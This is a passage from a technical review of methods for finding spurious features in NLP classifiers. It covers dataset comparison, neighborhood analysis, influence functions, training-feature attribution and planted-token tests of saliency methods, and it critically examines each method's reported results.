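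Wang and colleagues' results suggest that their code differed from the printed formula. In a test on biographies of surgeons and physicians, their ten highest-ranked words include both "he", which goes with surgeons in those data, and "she", which goes with physicians. The averages for these words should have opposite signs, so the printed formula could rank only one of them. Anyone reusing the method could take the absolute value of each average first, or rank the words for each label separately.

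Words that never occur in the second dataset are also a problem, because they have no average there and their penalty divides by zero. These are exactly the words the subtraction is supposed to catch, and presumably they get the lowest score.

The paper's main text and its algorithm also describe the averaging differently. The main text divides a word's total by the number of all tokens in the dataset, while the algorithm divides it by the number of times the word occurs, as in the example above. The algorithm is probably right, because dividing by all tokens would favour common words so heavily that there would be little need to penalise rare ones.

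### What annotators thought of the lists

Wang and colleagues showed each word to three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, along with several sentences that contained it, and asked "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". Workers answered yes or no based on most of the sentences, and a word counted as spurious if the answer was no. Agreement was good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect). The table gives the share of the top 50 words that workers judged spurious after each step.

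| | Ranking only | After subtraction | After swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first column shows that a top-*k* list alone is weak evidence of spuriousness. Only one of the 50 most important words in SST-2 was spurious by this measure. The SST-2 list starts with "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating", which a sentiment classifier should use. The kitchen list starts with "utensils", "thermometer" and "Cuisinart".

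Some methods still treat words as suspect because they have high importance. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) flags roughly the top quarter of tokens in each text as potentially spurious and has a language model fill in replacements. It keeps the new text only if the predicted label stays the same, and this check is the only safeguard for sentiment words like "terrific".

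Subtraction added only one spurious word to the SST-2 list, probably because film reviews contain many words of praise that are rare in restaurant reviews. Swapping helped far more, but annotators still thought that about two thirds of the remaining words determined the sentiment.

The perfect score on kitchen reviews is less impressive than it looks, because most English words don't determine the sentiment of a sentence. A random list of household objects would also score close to 1.00. The final lists are more informative than a random one because their spurious words had high importance, averaging 0.95 for kitchen reviews and 0.85 for SST-2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

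The Yelp figures are harder to interpret. As Wang and colleagues describe the experiment, the model was trained on film reviews, without any labeled restaurant reviews, so it can't have picked up "burgers", "patio" or "pancakes" from a coincidence in Yelp's labels. The list shows which words a film-review classifier attends to in unfamiliar text, which may be useful, but these words are not spurious features of its training data.

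Some of the annotators' judgments are also debatable. They labeled "recycled" as spurious in SST-2, though calling a film recycled is usually a complaint. They did the same with "cannot" in Yelp, though removing a negation can easily change a review's meaning.

When Wang and colleagues replaced attention with integrated gradients, the share of spurious words in the final top 50 rose only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34 on SST-2 and from 0.56 to 0.60 on Yelp. In the top 10, attention did better by one word on each dataset. The pipeline evidently doesn't depend on attention, though similar shares don't mean that the two methods chose the same words or that either is faithful to the model.

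### Surgeons and physicians

One task had a list of suspected spurious words to check against. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of short biographies in which a classifier has to tell surgeons from other physicians. More than 80% of the surgeons were men, and the researchers made the imbalance more extreme by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender would strongly predict the label. Their BERT classifier scored 97.2% with the gendered words present and 95.0% without them. This drop was already good evidence that the classifier relied on gendered words, before anyone ranked words by importance.

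They also listed gendered words that the classifier should not use. Wang and colleagues treated 12 of these as the correct answers: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "himself", "herself" and five forms of "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". Six of the top 10 words from their method were on this list, and nine of the 12 were in the top 50. The other four in the top 10 were "reviews", "been", "favorite" and "practices". Some of those may be spurious too, since the list covers only gender. The result is encouraging, but the tenfold cut makes these words much easier to find than in ordinary biographies.

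Wang and colleagues then masked the spurious words in the training texts, the test texts or both. All figures are percentages, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Words masked in | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Test texts | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Training texts | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

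Masking in training nearly closes the gap, but only because accuracy for women falls by seven points, with no gain for men. Masking in both barely changes the gap or the overall accuracy, probably in part because other words in a biography also reveal gender.

These averages do not reliably show whether the classifier has become fairer. Almost all the women in the data are physicians, so a model that calls every woman a physician gets nearly all of them right. Such a model would harm the few female surgeons and male physicians, whose results the table does not show separately. Lower overall accuracy is also not necessarily a bad sign here, because using gender raises accuracy on test data with the same imbalance.

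Masking spurious words changed accuracy on reviews only slightly. When the researchers masked these words in both training and test texts, the accuracy of a model trained on kitchen reviews rose from 71.45% to 72.82% on SST-2, while that of a model trained on SST-2 fell from 84.30% to 83.74% on electronics reviews. On kitchen reviews that contained spurious words, masking in training corrected some of the original model's errors. Accuracy on those reviews stayed at 99.15%, however, so the model trained with masking must have made about as many new errors.

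### When the second dataset misleads

Comparing datasets finds words that matter in one dataset but not in another. Spurious words often behave this way, but so do some genuine words, such as "delicious". Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and added the swapping step to address it, yet the SST-2 results suggest that many genuine words are still flagged as spurious after the swap. This is especially likely for a genuine word with no good synonym, since any substitute will change the meaning of the sentence.

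The opposite error occurs when both datasets have the same bias. A word that is spurious in both has high importance in both, so subtraction removes it from the list. The kitchen and electronics reviews both come from Amazon, and a model trained on either scored at least 98% on the other, so the method would probably miss any habit common to Amazon reviewers.

The danger is greater in natural language inference, where crowd workers wrote many of the sentences under similar instructions. Gururangan and colleagues cite work that found similar annotation biases in several inference datasets, and *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes such biases as widespread. A comparison of two of these datasets could easily miss a word like "nobody" because it would be important in both. The second dataset therefore has to share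 the task but not the way people collected and labelled the texts, and someone has to know enough about both datasets to judge that.

Relying on attention is another weakness, because Pruthi and colleagues showed that people can train a model to give very little attention to words it still uses.

### Comparing a word's neighbours before and after training

RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, learns from large amounts of unlabelled text before it is fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples for a task). *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares the model before and after fine-tuning, so its method needs no second dataset.

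They feed the model a single word and average the outputs of its last layer, which gives a vector for that word. The word's neighbours are those with the most similar vectors among the 50,265 entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary. If fine-tuning moves a neutral word in among words of praise or abuse, the classifier has probably begun to treat it like them. To measure this, they take the 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, $n_i$ and $n'_i$, and compute

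$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \bigl|f^*(n_i) - f^*(n'_i)\bigr|$$

where $f^*$ is the probability, in percent, that a reference classifier gives to one of the two labels.

To test the idea, they removed Amazon reviews from the training data until every review containing "movie" was negative and every review containing "book" was positive. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards, its neighbours included "flawed" and "disappointing", and its score was 67.4, compared with 0.09 when the training data were an ordinary sample. The word "film", which they had not manipulated, scored 0.03 in both cases.

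The model relied on the words "book" and "movie". It correctly classified 95.7% of reviews with the same bias, but only 53.3% of ordinary reviews that contained either word. Freezing RoBERTa's original weights and training only a small set of added parameters raised accuracy on the ordinary reviews to 92.9%. This is good evidence that the shift in the vectors helps cause the errors.

The reference classifier in this experiment was trained on unbiased data, which nobody has when looking for unknown features. On unaltered datasets, Chew and colleagues therefore used the fine-tuned model itself as the reference, so its own biases can distort the scores. The method still showed a clear change in the neighbours of "Spielberg", which appears in positive texts 92% of the time in SST-2. They were "spiegel", "rosenberg" and "iceberg" before fine-tuning, and "exquisite", "lasting" and "remarkable"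 after it.

Chew and colleagues' annotators judged 53% of the top 50 words in SST-2 spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues. The share was 40% for Amazon reviews and 43% for toxic comments. The two SST-2 figures aren't directly comparable because the annotators answered different questions. Chew and colleagues asked whether a word was "causally related to the labels", with "amazing" as an example of yes and "computer" as an example of no. Their annotators might answer no for a word like "problem", though someone who sees it in a complaint might answer yes. They confirmed "problem" and "not" as spurious in SST-2, and "average" and "flashy" in the Amazon reviews, so 53% may well be too high.

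Genuine features that have a special meaning in one field also cause difficulty here. "Wooden" has neutral neighbours in general text, but in a film review it usually describes bad acting. A classifier that learned this correctly would move the word towards other criticisms and give it a high score.

The method in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024) also doesn't need a second dataset. It averages each word's importance for a class, then uses word embeddings to check whether the important words are related in meaning to the class. This seems better suited to topics such as sport than to a label like "positive", which has no obvious vocabulary.

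### Combining saliency with word counts

Another possibility is to check whether the words a model uses are those most strongly tied to a label in the training data. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, measure that tie with local mutual information:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

This score is the PMI from the first section multiplied by how often the word and label occur together, so it strongly favours common words. In that section's invented SNLI example, the word with 20,000 occurrences scores about 60 times as high as the word with 12. For each label, Du and colleagues take the top 5% of words by this score, which are mostly function words, negations, punctuation and numbers. They then use integrated gradients to find the most important words in each training example and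 check whether these are in the top 5%.

In MNLI, an inference dataset with 392,702 training pairs, the most important word belonged to that group in 25.3% of examples. At least one of the top two words belonged to it in 51.3% of examples, and at least one of the top three in 66.0%. For FEVER, where the model checks a claim against evidence, the figures were 10.8%, 26.9% and 31.4%.

Du and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on such words, but the percentages alone don't establish this. The top 5% of the vocabulary includes many of the most common words, which could easily make up a quarter of any text, so a word picked at random might fall in that group about as often. Du and colleagues also applied integrated gradients only to the layers above BERT, whose output for each word contains information from the surrounding words.

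The evidence that the model makes little use of the premise, half of its input, is more convincing. In MNLI, the most important word was in the hypothesis for 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs.

Du and colleagues combine the word check with a second clue, that models tend to learn shortcuts early. If an example's importance scores after the first pass through the training data are similar to those at the end, they treat the example as more likely to involve a shortcut. They add the two measures together and train a new model to be less confident on examples with a high total. On a harder MNLI test set, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 77.1%, but it fell to 73.7% when they shuffled the totals among the examples. The totals therefore contain information about which examples encourage shortcuts, but not about which word is responsible.

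Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, applied the word check to five models and eight datasets, and counted a prediction as based on a shortcut when the top three words matched the label's top 5%. More than half of the predictions met this criterion in every dataset. On SST-2 the share was between 84% and 89%, depending on the model. But the rule also counts words that legitimately express sentiment. In their illustration, the shortcuts in "This is awesome!" are the exclamation mark and "awesome", and those in "This is tragic..." include "tragic". A classifier that used the right words to label every review correctly would therefore get a similar score.

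## Ratings, tweets and yes/no questions: adding evidence from training examples

Saliency scores show which words of a text a model uses, but not where in the training data it learned to use them. They also cover only the text being classified, so they miss any training pattern that text doesn't contain. *Training-example attribution* ranks the training examples by how much each contributed to a single prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues combine the two approaches by finding the influential training examples and then highlighting the words that made them influential.

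### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

The direct way to measure an example's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. For a whole dataset, that would mean training the model thousands of times. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a statistical technique that estimates the result without retraining. It uses the loss $L$, a number that is high when the model gives an example's label a low probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small. The influence of training example $z$ on test example $z_{\text{test}}$, with the sign chosen so that helpful examples score above zero, is

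$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The gradient on the right measures how the loss on $z$ changes with the parameters. The inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, converts this gradient into a shift in the parameters, which is smaller in directions where the training loss curves more sharply. The gradient on the left converts the shift into a change in the test loss. Removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples should raise the test loss by about $I/n$.

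The formula is easier to read for a logistic regression on word counts $\mathbf{x}$, with labels $y$ of 1 and −1:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = y\,y_{\text{test}}\,(1-p)(1-p_{\text{test}})\;\mathbf{x}_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1}\mathbf{x}$$

Here $p$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the probabilities the model gives to the correct labels of the training text and the test text. Without $H^{-1}$, the last part would measure how many words the two texts share. A training text therefore tends to have a large influence if the model fits it badly and it shares words with the test text.

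Koh and Liang used the method to find a fault they had created. Their model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 127 features of 20,000 patients. Three of the 24 young children in the data had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving four, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang traced one of the errors, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. They also calculated the influence of each feature in those four records and found that the child marker accounted for much of their influence.

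Influence functions assume that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neither holds for a network like BERT. Outliers and mislabelled examples can also dominate the results. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) found that the same ones came up for many different test inputs. It divides each score by $\sqrt{I(z,z)}$, which reduces the scores of examples that affect the whole model. In an image classifier, the five most influential examples for each of 10,000 test images came from 4,869 different images before this change and about 26,430 after it.

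Computing time is another obstacle. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, needed about five minutes per test text to compute influence over the top five layers of BERT. Using only the last layer took less than a hundredth of a second. They also tried similarity search, which ranks training texts by how close the vectors entering the model's last layer are to the test text's vector. A similar text isn't necessarily influential, but the method did well when they removed the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained. On SST-2, the probability of the original prediction fell by 0.54 with similarity search, 0.53 with influence functions and 0.02 with random removal. On MNLI, the inference dataset, the drops were 0.27, 0.41 and 0.03.

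### Influential examples and word overlap

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) used influence functions to look for an abstract feature, the overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis. They trained one BERT model for sentiment on 10,000 sentences from SST-2 and another for inference on 10,000 pairs from MNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged into a single "non-entailment" label. Removing the tenth of the training examples that the influence functions ranked as most supportive lowered the models' confidence in their predictions by 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random tenth changed confidence by less than 2% in both tasks, so the rankings were informative.

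Han and colleagues then compared influence with gradient-times-input saliency. The two methods agreed in sentiment classification, where training sentences containing the test sentence's most salient word tended to be more influential. In natural language inference, the trend was the opposite. They argue that highlighting single words suits tasks where individual words indicate the label, whereas inference depends on relations between words.

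One example pairs the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted entailment. The training example that most supported this prediction was "Because you're having fun" paired with an identical sentence, and another supportive example was "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". Neither pair involves managers or passive verbs, but the two texts in each pair share most of their words. The model may therefore have predicted entailment because the premise and hypothesis also share words.

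To measure this, Han and colleagues plotted every training pair's influence on a test prediction against its word overlap and fitted a quadratic curve. A positive coefficient means high-overlap pairs are common among both the most supportive and the most opposing examples. They tested on HANS, where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise but only half the pairs are entailments. The average coefficient was 0.0033 on HANS and 0.00065 on ordinary MNLI pairs. When they added "not" to the hypotheses of HANS entailments, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

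The measure responds to the right properties of the text, but it doesn't show what determined the label. The coefficient was practically the same whether the model called the HANS pairs entailments or non-entailments. High-overlap training pairs may also rank highly only because they resemble the test pair. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding a feature in the influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model exploited it. Someone also has to think of word overlap before the method can measure it.

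### Highlighting words inside the training examples

A person who reads a list of influential examples still has to guess what they have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' method, *training-feature attribution*, narrows this down by scoring the words within each training example. One version takes the gradient of the influence score itself:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} I(z, z_{\text{test}})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ in training example $z$. The result measures how a word in a training text affects that text's influence on the prediction.

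In their illustration, a model wrongly labels the tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic. Highlights on the tweet might fall on several tokens. But one influential training example is "shut up!", and a highlight on its exclamation mark suggests that the model associates punctuation with abuse.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Assemble a validation set, preferably one that includes texts the model finds difficult.
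2. For each text, score its own words, find the influential training examples and score the words in those examples.
3. To find suspicious tokens, count which ones repeatedly come out on top. To find abstract features, read the highlighted training examples and look for a pattern.
4. Edit the validation texts to change the candidate feature, and check whether the predictions change.

The last step turns a candidate into evidence of reliance, so it matters more than the choice of scoring method.

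For the counting in step 3, they take the 10% of training examples with the highest influence scores and the 10% with the lowest, find each example's top token, and rank these tokens by frequency. Alternatively, they train a logistic regression to separate the most and least influential examples, and list the words with the largest weights. They find the examples by similarity search or by Barshan and colleagues' relative influence, calculated for BERT's last layer only. To get a token's gradient score, they average its slopes instead of taking the vector's length, a choice other researchers have criticised.

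### Ratings in film reviews

In the first case, the answer was already known. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, had found that an IMDB classifier relied on ratings that reviewers wrote into their texts. MiCE hides the words with the largest gradients, has a language model fill the gaps with text that fits the opposite label, and searches for the smallest edit that flips the prediction. In one enthusiastic review, changing only "7/10" to "4/10" was enough. Among 902 edits that altered at most 5% of a review, those that turned a positive prediction negative removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than the frequency of these tokens would suggest. The classifier was 95.9% accurate, so the reliance was not a sign of poor training.

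Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews, then edited the ratings in 100 test reviews that each contained one. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of predictions. Subtracting it from 10, so that 1 became 9, flipped 34%. Replacing it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones flipped 38%. Deletion has a smaller effect because the rest of the review usually supports the same label, whereas an inverted rating contradicts it. The model therefore relies on ratings, which may or may not be acceptable in a particular application. *Seeing stars* describes an older film-review collection that avoided the problem by automatically removing explicit ratings.

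The table shows how often each method ranked a number from 1 to 10 among its top five tokens for a film review. The last column instead shows, for the inference case below, how often the top token in the training example appeared in both of that example's sentences.

| Method | Film reviews (%) | Inference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Gradients on the test text | 64.0 | – |
| Integrated gradients on the test text | 78.0 | – |
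| Relative influence, all words weighted equally | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Similarity search and gradients | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Similarity search and integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| Similarity search and logistic regression | 99.0 | – |
| Relative influence and gradients | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Relative influence and integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| Relative influence and logistic regression | 48.0 | – |

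The best combinations almost always found the ratings, but two of the six did worse than integrated gradients alone. Logistic regression gave the best result with similarity search and the worst with relative influence, so a user looking for an unknown feature couldn't tell in advance which combination to trust. Word counts did poorly. Only one of the top five tokens by PMI was a number, and none of the top five by Gardner and colleagues' significance test were, though ratings did appear in that test's top ten. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the other methods were given test reviews that all contained the feature.

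### Why highlights on the test pair cannot show overlap

The inference case used 1,000 HANS pairs and a BERT model trained on 10,000 MNLI pairs. Ordinary highlighting fails here because every word of a HANS hypothesis also appears in the premise. Suppose the premise is "The banker is in a tall building", the hypothesis is "the banker is tall", and the method highlights "banker". Even if the score for each word is perfectly faithful, the highlight doesn't show whether the model uses the word itself or the fact that it appears in both sentences.

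Most training pairs contain both shared and unshared words. If the highlighted words in these pairs are repeatedly shared ones, that suggests overlap matters. With similarity search, the top token was a shared word in 71.6% or 80.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% at random.

Part of that gain comes from the examples and not the highlights. In the earlier comparison by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, the average overlap was 0.57 among the ten examples that similarity search ranked highest and 0.40 among random ones, so even a word picked at random from the top-ranked examples would more often be a shared one. Similarly, the table shows that relative influence already gives 32.0% when all words are weighted equally, and adding gradients raises this only to 37.9%. A model that reasoned properly about the two sentences would also need to attend to the words they share, so the highlights make overlap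 a candidate spurious feature but don't show that the model misuses it.

For the remaining cases, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used integrated gradients on test texts. On training examples they used relative influence with gradients, although it had the lowest inference score of the four combinations they tried.

### Punctuation and "white" in hate-speech tweets

The tweets came from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), which collected them by searching for words from a hate-speech lexicon. Crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. Earlier research had found that hate-speech detectors tend to give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American English, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for features that might cause such errors. They trained on 5,000 tweets and ignored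 words from the lexicon, which are genuine signs of abuse.

Reading the influential training tweets revealed nothing obvious. On misclassified tweets, the tokens that integrated gradients most often ranked highest were the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". The combined method's list was "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

They then replaced each token with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. Masking a random token flipped 1.8% of predictions on average. Masking "white" flipped 33.3%, and masking the other nine tokens flipped between 5.0% ("trash") and 13.6% ("you"), so the model relies on these tokens more than on most others. Masking the six tokens from the combined method flipped 13.8% of predictions on average, compared with 11.2% for the six from ordinary saliency (integrated gradients), but without "white" the combined method's average would be only 9.8%. Pezeshkpour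 and colleagues don't report how many tweets contained each token, so the result for "white" may be based on only a handful of tweets.

Some of these tokens may not be spurious. "White trash" is an insult, and *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (2023), which uses the same three labels, reproduces tweets containing the phrase that are labelled "hate speech". Masking "white" in such a tweet removes half of the insult and might change the correct label too. "You" can also matter, because it shows that the writer is addressing someone directly. Punctuation is a more convincing example of a spurious feature, since replacing a colon rarely makes a tweet less hateful. None of the tokens is particular to African-American English, so the lists don't explain the bias that prompted the search.

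### The wording of yes/no questions

In BoolQ, the model reads a passage from Wikipedia and answers a yes/no question about it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had no particular spurious feature in mind when they looked at the questions their model got wrong. They noticed that the most influential training questions often had the same structure as the test question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential one was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?". For each test question containing "same", they then used a logistic regression to separate the ten most influential training examples from the ten least influential. In half of these cases, "same" was among the ten words with the largest weights.

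Two rewrites of questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" tested the candidate. Changing the question to "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but it flipped 10% of predictions. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should always reverse the answer, but it flipped only 23%.

The model evidently handles these questions badly, but the second result is weak evidence that it relies on their structure. A model that answered from the passage alone would flip 0% of the time, so the low figure could mean that the wording affects the model's answers too little. The 10% from the first rewrite is better evidence, although the slightly ungrammatical "Is X and Y" may account for some of it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also concede that question structure does not correlate with either answer in this dataset, so it doesn't meet their own definition of an artifact.

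In all four cases, a simpler method also found the pattern. Saliency on the test texts alone found the ratings and most of the suspicious tokens in tweets, and reading influential examples alone revealed word overlap and question structure. The combined method is the only one listed as working in all four cases, which makes it useful when nobody knows whether the pattern will be a single word or something more abstract.

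### Nine students look for planted words

Finding a known feature is easier than finding a new one, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether the methods helped other people. They altered IMDB reviews so that certain words predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", into positive reviews. In another, they replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common first names. In the third, male pronouns appeared only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

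Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning each did three tasks, with a different method and type of planted word each time. In each task, they saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and had to name the planted words and the label that went with them. They could also type in their own texts and see the model's predictions.

| | Planted words identified (%) | Correct label given (%) | Texts tried | Minutes |
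|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples only | 3.7 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6 | 100.0 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Combined method | 47.0 | 94.5 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Influential examples alone were almost useless. Participants found an average of 3.7% of the planted words, the same average you would get if one student found a third of them and the other eight found none. Most participants gave up early on this task, perhaps because they had to read several long reviews and guess what connected them.

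The gap between the other two methods is less certain. Each average comes from nine people and has no error estimate, and a few lucky guesses could account for much of the difference. Methods were paired with types of planted word at random, so one method may also have been paired with more of the easier words. Participants also spent about two minutes longer with the combined method and tried more texts of their own. The highlights may have given them better ideas to test, or the extra testing may have helped.

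Unlike a real investigator, the students also knew that specific words had been tied to the labels, so the study gives no evidence about abstract features. It also left out word counts, on the grounds that these don't explain individual errors. But someone who only wants to clean the data could probably have used a simple count to find a word that the researchers had inserted into hundreds of positive reviews.

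### Dependence on the right validation texts

Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good validation set. All 100 film reviews contained a rating, and other researchers had designed HANS to expose reliance on word overlap. Someone who can build such a set already suspects the feature, and could often go straight to the editing step. In an ordinary sample of reviews, ratings would affect fewer predictions and might not top the list.

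The validation texts don't always have to contain the feature, though, as long as the feature causes errors on them. Bacha and George (2025) show this with images in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They added a red square to every training picture of a sheep, and the model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one of these test pictures, a standard saliency method highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to highlight. The most influential training pictures showed sheep with the square, and the combined method highlighted the square in those pictures. A text classifier could fail in the same way on reviews without ratings, but none of the four text cases tests this.

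The method also depends on how well influence scores reflect what happened in training. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small image networks but often wrong for deep ones. Using only BERT's last layer makes the calculation more stable but leaves out whatever the other layers learned from an example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of changing the data.

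*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influential examples contain the property a model learned from them. The researchers trained small language models with and without the sentences that had a given property, and kept the test cases that only the full model got right. For one grammatical construction, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences had the property. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30% in their largest model, while a plain keyword search found sentences with reflexives every time. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were only related to the test case, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". The study used language models rather than classifiers, but the same could happen with classifiers of reviews or tweets, where a highlighted word might only be related to the feature the model uses.

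## Planted tokens: testing which saliency methods find a known shortcut

In most of the cases so far, nobody knew for certain which words the model used. If a method highlights "trash" in a tweet, the word's plausibility doesn't show whether the model used it. Bastings and colleagues avoid this problem by creating the spurious feature themselves. They insert made-up tokens that determine the label, use accuracy to confirm that a model trained on these texts relies on the tokens, and then check whether each saliency method ranks them at the top.

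### Planting the tokens

In a blog post about the work, two of the co-authors, Katja Filippova and Sebastian Ebert, call two of the made-up tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The team planted three types of shortcut:

- With a single token, any text that contains "zeroa" has label 0, and any text that contains "onea" has label 1.
- With a token in context, "zeroa" and "onea" fix the label only if a third special token is also in the text.
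- With an ordered pair, both tokens are in the text and the first one gives the label. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" has label 0 (negative), while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label of 1.

The two-token types imitate ratings in film reviews. A rating of "3 out of 10" makes a review negative, but a "3" alone does not, and neither would the same tokens in another order or far apart.

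The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose the type of shortcut that the saliency method should be able to find.
2. Copy random texts from a real dataset, insert the special tokens at random positions, and give each text the label that the shortcut dictates. Add these texts to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token types, also insert one special token on its own into some of the original texts and leave their labels alone.
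3. Build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
4. Train one model on the mixed data and a second model of the same kind on the original data.
5. Run both models on the test set. The first should score close to 100% and the second 50%.
6. Rank the tokens of each test text by saliency and see where the planted ones come.

Both checks in step 5 are necessary. The first model's 100% score shows that it has learned the shortcut and applies it consistently. The 50% score shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the label, so the first model can't have reached 100% in some other way.

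Bastings and colleagues planted all three types of shortcut in SST2, IMDB and the Wikipedia toxicity comments. On each of the nine resulting datasets, they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time. Every model trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on its test set, and every model trained on original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who looked only at the usual test score would not have noticed the shortcuts.

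### Two measures of a ranking

*Precision at k* is the share of the $k$ planted tokens that appear among the $k$ highest-ranked tokens, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Here $G(x)$ is the set of planted tokens in text $x$, and $k$ is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. *Mean rank* is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find all of them:

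$$\text{rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\min\{\,r : G(x) \subseteq \mathrm{top}_r(x)\,\}$$

(The paper's printed formula for rank has a set difference the wrong way round, so this version follows its definition in words.)

Suppose a text has two planted tokens, and a method ranks them 1st and 13th. Only one of them is in the top two, so precision is 0.5. One has to read 13 tokens to find both, so the rank is 13. If the second token had come 3rd, precision would still be 0.5, but the rank would be 3. Methods with similar precision can therefore have very different ranks. For the LSTM with ordered pairs in toxicity comments, the gradient norm had a precision of 0.56 and a mean rank of 13, while the averaged gradient had a precision of 0.60 and a mean rank of 21.

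### Results for BERT and the LSTM

The table gives the main methods' precision. Each cell lists the results for SST2, IMDB and toxicity comments, in that order. Integrated gradients uses BERT's [MASK] token as its baseline in the first half of the table and a zero vector in the second. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
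| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT, averaged gradient | 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.38, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.41, 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
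| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
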